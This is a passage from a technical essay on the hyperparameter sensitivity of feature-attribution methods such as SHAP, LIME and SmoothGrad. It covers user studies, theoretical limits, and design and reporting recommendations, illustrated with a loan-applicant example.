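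Published research often doesn't report the settings either. *A systematic review of machine learning models for management, prediction and classification* covers models for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. It found 13 studies that used feature importance, most of which did not specify how they obtained it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, July 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents described a recent project and could pick several answers to most questions.

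| Answer | Respondents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the method for ease of implementation or documentation | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose it for its popularity | 16 | 47.1% |
| Chose it for its rigorous research backing | 10 | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found the choice of parameters unclear | 9 | 26.5% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 | 23.5% |

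More respondents struggled to recognise a good explanation than to choose parameters. This suggests a standard for judging explanations would help them more than extra controls. The sample is small, though, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer. About three quarters of respondents found the methods at least moderately helpful.

If most users keep the default settings, those settings need to be good. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested the defaults in Captum, a library of explanation methods for neural networks. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news texts, changing only the starting weights, and kept those with accuracy within 5 percent of the best. They explained each input ten times at each sample count and measured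 how far apart the results were. Captum's defaults of 25 samples for Kernel SHAP and 50 for LIME were too low to give stable explanations for many of the models. On the breast-cancer data, 50 samples were enough for LIME with 65 of the 100 networks. For Kernel SHAP, 50 samples were not enough with any of the networks, while 75 were enough with 95 of them.

The table shows the average distance between two Kernel SHAP explanations of the same prediction.

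| Dataset | Features | 25 samples | 50 samples | 75 samples | 125 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 82,800 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 102,000 | 1,810 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The distances are probably enormous because Kernel SHAP fits a regression with one coefficient per feature, and 25 samples can't determine 30 coefficients. A library could prevent this without involving the user by tying the default sample count to the number of features.

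Müller and colleagues conclude that users need to tune the settings for each model individually. Their convergence test isn't ideal evidence for this, because it checks whether the next sample count on the list would halve the distance, and going from 50 to 75 samples usually shrinks sampling error by about 18 percent, whatever the model. The distances themselves are better evidence. With SmoothGrad and 100 samples on the breast-cancer data, they averaged 0.0128 with a standard deviation of 0.0070. A model with twice the average distance needs four times as many samples for the same precision, so one fixed count will be higher than some models need and too low for others. The researchers kept all baselines at zero, so their results apply only to approximation settings.

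### The missing validation score

One argument for giving users few settings is that explanations usually have no score that shows when to stop tuning. People tuning predictive models can use a validation score, usually the accuracy on data held back from training. Without such a score, users may choose settings arbitrarily or pick whichever result looks best. Alber made much of this argument in 2019, noting that explanation methods have no clear metric for selecting their settings. He also warned that confirmation bias may affect experts who judge the results by eye.

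A score makes it possible to tune a predictive model, but most people still adjust only a few parameters. *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping* (2022) analysed 41,867 programs written for Kaggle competitions with the scikit-learn library. Kaggle ranks entries by score, so these users had a reason to improve theirs, yet many of the library's parameters took only one value across all the programs. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) recorded people building models and found that experts mostly set their own parameters, whereas students tended to keep the defaults. Some users also ask for help despite having a score. In *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (2019), 36 of 849 questions about scikit-learn were about tuning. Without a score, people would presumably adjust even fewer parameters.

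Users also can't always choose between settings by validation score. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) simulates 50 practitioners who each draw ten splits of the data and try ten settings on each split. The range of settings they search determines which genes they report as important, even though accuracy stays the same.

Users tuning an explanation method sometimes have a score to guide them. For a sample count, they can add samples until the explanation stops changing. Krishna and colleagues did this in their experiments, or else used far more samples than earlier work recommended. Settings that define what the explanation measures are harder to choose. Deletion and insertion tests produce a score, but it depends on the tests' own settings, as Tětková and colleagues note. Twelve of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues used some quantitative metric. Their difficulty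 may be that several scores are available and favour different settings.

A second study by Krishna and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of how people choose between explanations without an agreed score. They showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations by different methods for the same prediction. Participants who saw a disagreement said which explanation they would rely on and why. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third (32 percent) concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to settle these, five had no way to settle them, and two suggested a metric such as fidelity to the model. The study compared different methods, but choosing between two kernel widths poses much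 the same problem.

Choosing by intuition is worrying because people may not recognise a bad explanation. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received census data, a trained model, and charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The questions covered six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. Participants noticed 2.5 of the six on average, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

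In a more worrying follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. They were as confident that the explanations were reasonable as the people who saw the correct charts. They had less confidence in the model, so they had noticed something wrong, but they seem to have blamed the model for a fault in the explanation. A user who tunes settings until the chart looks reasonable could easily make the same mistake. However, Kaur and colleagues had set up the tools themselves, so nobody has observed this kind of tuning directly. Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, ran a similar study with ten participants at the bank ING. Unclear charts again led some of them to rely on intuition.

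User satisfaction isn't a reliable guide either. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested explanations with professional fraud analysts. Adding an explanation to the model's score slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their decisions, but they reported more confidence in those decisions. A company that chose between the two versions by asking its analysts would probably have picked the slower one. Researchers can also be vague about how they chose settings. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier test with three fraud analysts, says only that "a few sensitivity tests" determined them.

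Trying many settings makes a pleasing result likely, even if each setting is unlikely to produce one. Suppose an engineer wants a certain feature ranked first, and each of ten settings has an independent 10 percent chance of putting it there. The probability that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 percent. Neighbouring settings usually give similar results, so the true figure would be lower. But someone who sees only the chosen explanation can't tell how many settings the engineer tried.

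### When the question supplies a test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argue that an attribution can be tested once the user states a concrete task. If an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would improve her score, the lender can raise the income in her file and run the model again. They also prove that many attributions can't be relied on to answer such a question.

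Their theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness, so that the scores add up to the output's difference from the baseline, and are also linear. A linear method, in their sense, treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of separate functions of the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose a user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input. For any decision rule,

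$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the models that fall, of correctly answering "falls", and specificity is the corresponding probability for models that rise. A coin toss has ½ for each and so reaches the limit already.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is 0 and the baseline is −1, and take two models, $f(x) = x$ and a function $g$ that equals $-x$ between −0.2 and 0.2. To the left of −0.2, $g$ falls in a straight line to −1 at the baseline. Both functions output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so a complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The general proof does the same for any two local behaviours. It leaves the model unchanged near the input and changes it further away, where the baseline lies, until the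 attribution has the desired value. The proof requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, so the theorem doesn't apply to linear models.

Because the guarantee concerns the worst case, an attribution could still be a good guide for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range to see how each network actually behaved, then tried to predict that behavior from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted it about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

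The tests covered small changes near the input, whereas SHAP divides up the difference in the model's output between the input and a reference that may be far away. The results therefore don't show that SHAP is wrong about what it computes. A lender that wants to know why an applicant scored worse than an approved profile is asking about the kind of difference SHAP divides up. But it would be a mistake to tell the applicant to increase a feature slightly just because it has a large share.

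Direct queries have a guarantee of their own. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ times the distance that the input moves, and we want to know whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. With $n$ random trials, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

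With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials detect the effect 92 percent of the time. If the effect might require ten pixels of a watermark to change together, a trial must happen to succeed on all ten at once, and about 20,000 trials are needed. The number of trials needed also depends on $L$, which is hard to know for a real network. With $L = 100$, a single feature needs about 575 trials to reach 90 percent.

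An engineer can use an attribution to suggest which features matter, then query the model to check them. Queries can also provide the validation score that attributions otherwise lack. She could compute SmoothGrad at several noise levels, pick the one that best predicts the query results on one set of inputs, and confirm the choice on another. This would justify the choice for the question those queries test, but a different question might favour a different noise level.

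A test of attribution quality is of little use for tuning if it takes too much computation to run. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that score training examples instead of input features. The standard test there is how well the scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data, which can take hundreds or thousands of retrainings. Tuning matters, since raising one method's regularisation from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its result on this test, and the best settings differed between datasets and models. Yet benchmark studies have largely kept the settings from the original papers. Wang and colleagues found a way to choose the regularisation without retraining, and used the standard test to confirm that it worked. Feature attributions take less computation to test, because a direct query needs only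 one run of the model.

### Rules for designing a method

An explanation method should have few definitional settings. Three settings with five values each allow 125 different attributions. The best way to remove a setting is to derive it from the question. If a lender wants to compare applicants with a certain approved profile, that profile is the baseline and nobody needs to tune it. A method can also hide a setting without removing it. Gradient × input has no baseline to choose, but it implicitly compares every feature with zero, and the user should know this.

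Software can handle the approximation settings itself by drawing samples in batches until the gap between the last feature on the list and the next one is at least three standard errors. If the gap is 0.02 and the standard error after 100 samples is also 0.02, the standard error must fall to a third, which takes about 900 samples in total. Automatic sampling is more convenient than the remedies Müller and colleagues consider, which are to offer no default or a very large one. Like S-LIME, the program needs a limit on sampling, and it should report a tie if it reaches that limit. Checking after every batch also makes the run more likely to end early by chance, which is a reason to require three standard errors instead of two.

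*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines whether SHAP and LIME reveal relationships in the model's training data. Averaging many explanations did not fully correct their misalignment with the data. Users therefore can't rely on more computation to fix this, because even an explanation that describes the model precisely can misrepresent the data.

Reports should give ranges as well as single scores. Hwang and colleagues argue against presenting one run of SHAP as the explanation and recommend reporting the distribution over repeated runs. It would help to report the range over random seeds separately from the range over baselines, because only the range over seeds is a margin of error. Most readers would probably take both for the same kind of uncertainty. Hwang and colleagues leave how to explain such variation to non-experts for future work.

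If the method can't separate two features, the list should show them as tied. In a refusal notice, only the deployed model's own scores can justify a tie. If three features are tied and the notice has room for only two reasons, the lender needs a rule for choosing among them, and it should write that rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.

A team can choose the explanation method's settings on one set of cases, record them, and apply them unchanged to new cases. This prevents anyone from adjusting them to get a pleasing explanation of a particular decision, but it may lock in a poor choice. The team should be able to correct a poor choice, as long as it records the change and applies it to everyone. A team could still pick settings that make the model look good in general, so someone outside the team should be able to vary them.

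### The engineer and the loan applicant

Whether a more stable method is worth the tuning depends on who is affected by its explanations. Plain gradients need no tuning, but on the HELOC credit data, SmoothGrad preserved an applicant's top five features across retraining far more often.

SmoothGrad is probably worth tuning for an engineer who maintains a model. Trying five noise levels on 200 inputs with 50 samples each takes 50,000 gradient calculations, which is manageable for a small model, and she may need to do it only occasionally. She can test the result with direct queries and try another noise level if it fails. She can also keep the plain gradient to check the model's sensitivity to tiny changes, which SmoothGrad tends to hide. If she only wants to investigate one odd prediction, a gradient and a few queries may be quicker than tuning.

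A loan applicant receives only one list of reasons. She can't rerun the method, see what other settings would have produced, or query the model. She bears the consequences of the lender's tuning. A stable list is less useful to her if it may be consistently wrong, and she can't check whether it is.

A method with no settings can still fail to explain why an applicant scored worse than someone who was approved. Where the model's output is flat, the gradient gives income a score of zero, even if low income is the main reason for the difference. SmoothGrad uses gradients from a wider neighbourhood but still doesn't compare the two applicants. Explaining the difference requires a method with a reference profile, which is a definitional setting. The lender should use the same profile for everyone it compares on the same terms, because otherwise it could choose whichever profile gives the least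 awkward reasons for each person.

The lender can reduce the remaining choices by using a simpler model, such as a GAM, whose output is a sum $\sum_j f_j(x_j)$. For a reference profile $r$, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give feature $j$ the score $f_j(x_j) - f_j(r_j)$, with no sampling, so the profile is the only setting left to choose. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, the GAM was as accurate as the boosted trees that SHAP explained (90.7 against 90.4 percent), and survey participants read the GAM's charts more accurately than SHAP's.

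That is a single dataset. A GAM with one curve per feature also can't represent a penalty that applies only when a short credit history and high utilisation occur together, and retraining can still shift attribution between correlated features. But an applicant who asks why her notice changed would at least get an answer about the model or the reference profile, because the lender would have no other setting to adjust.
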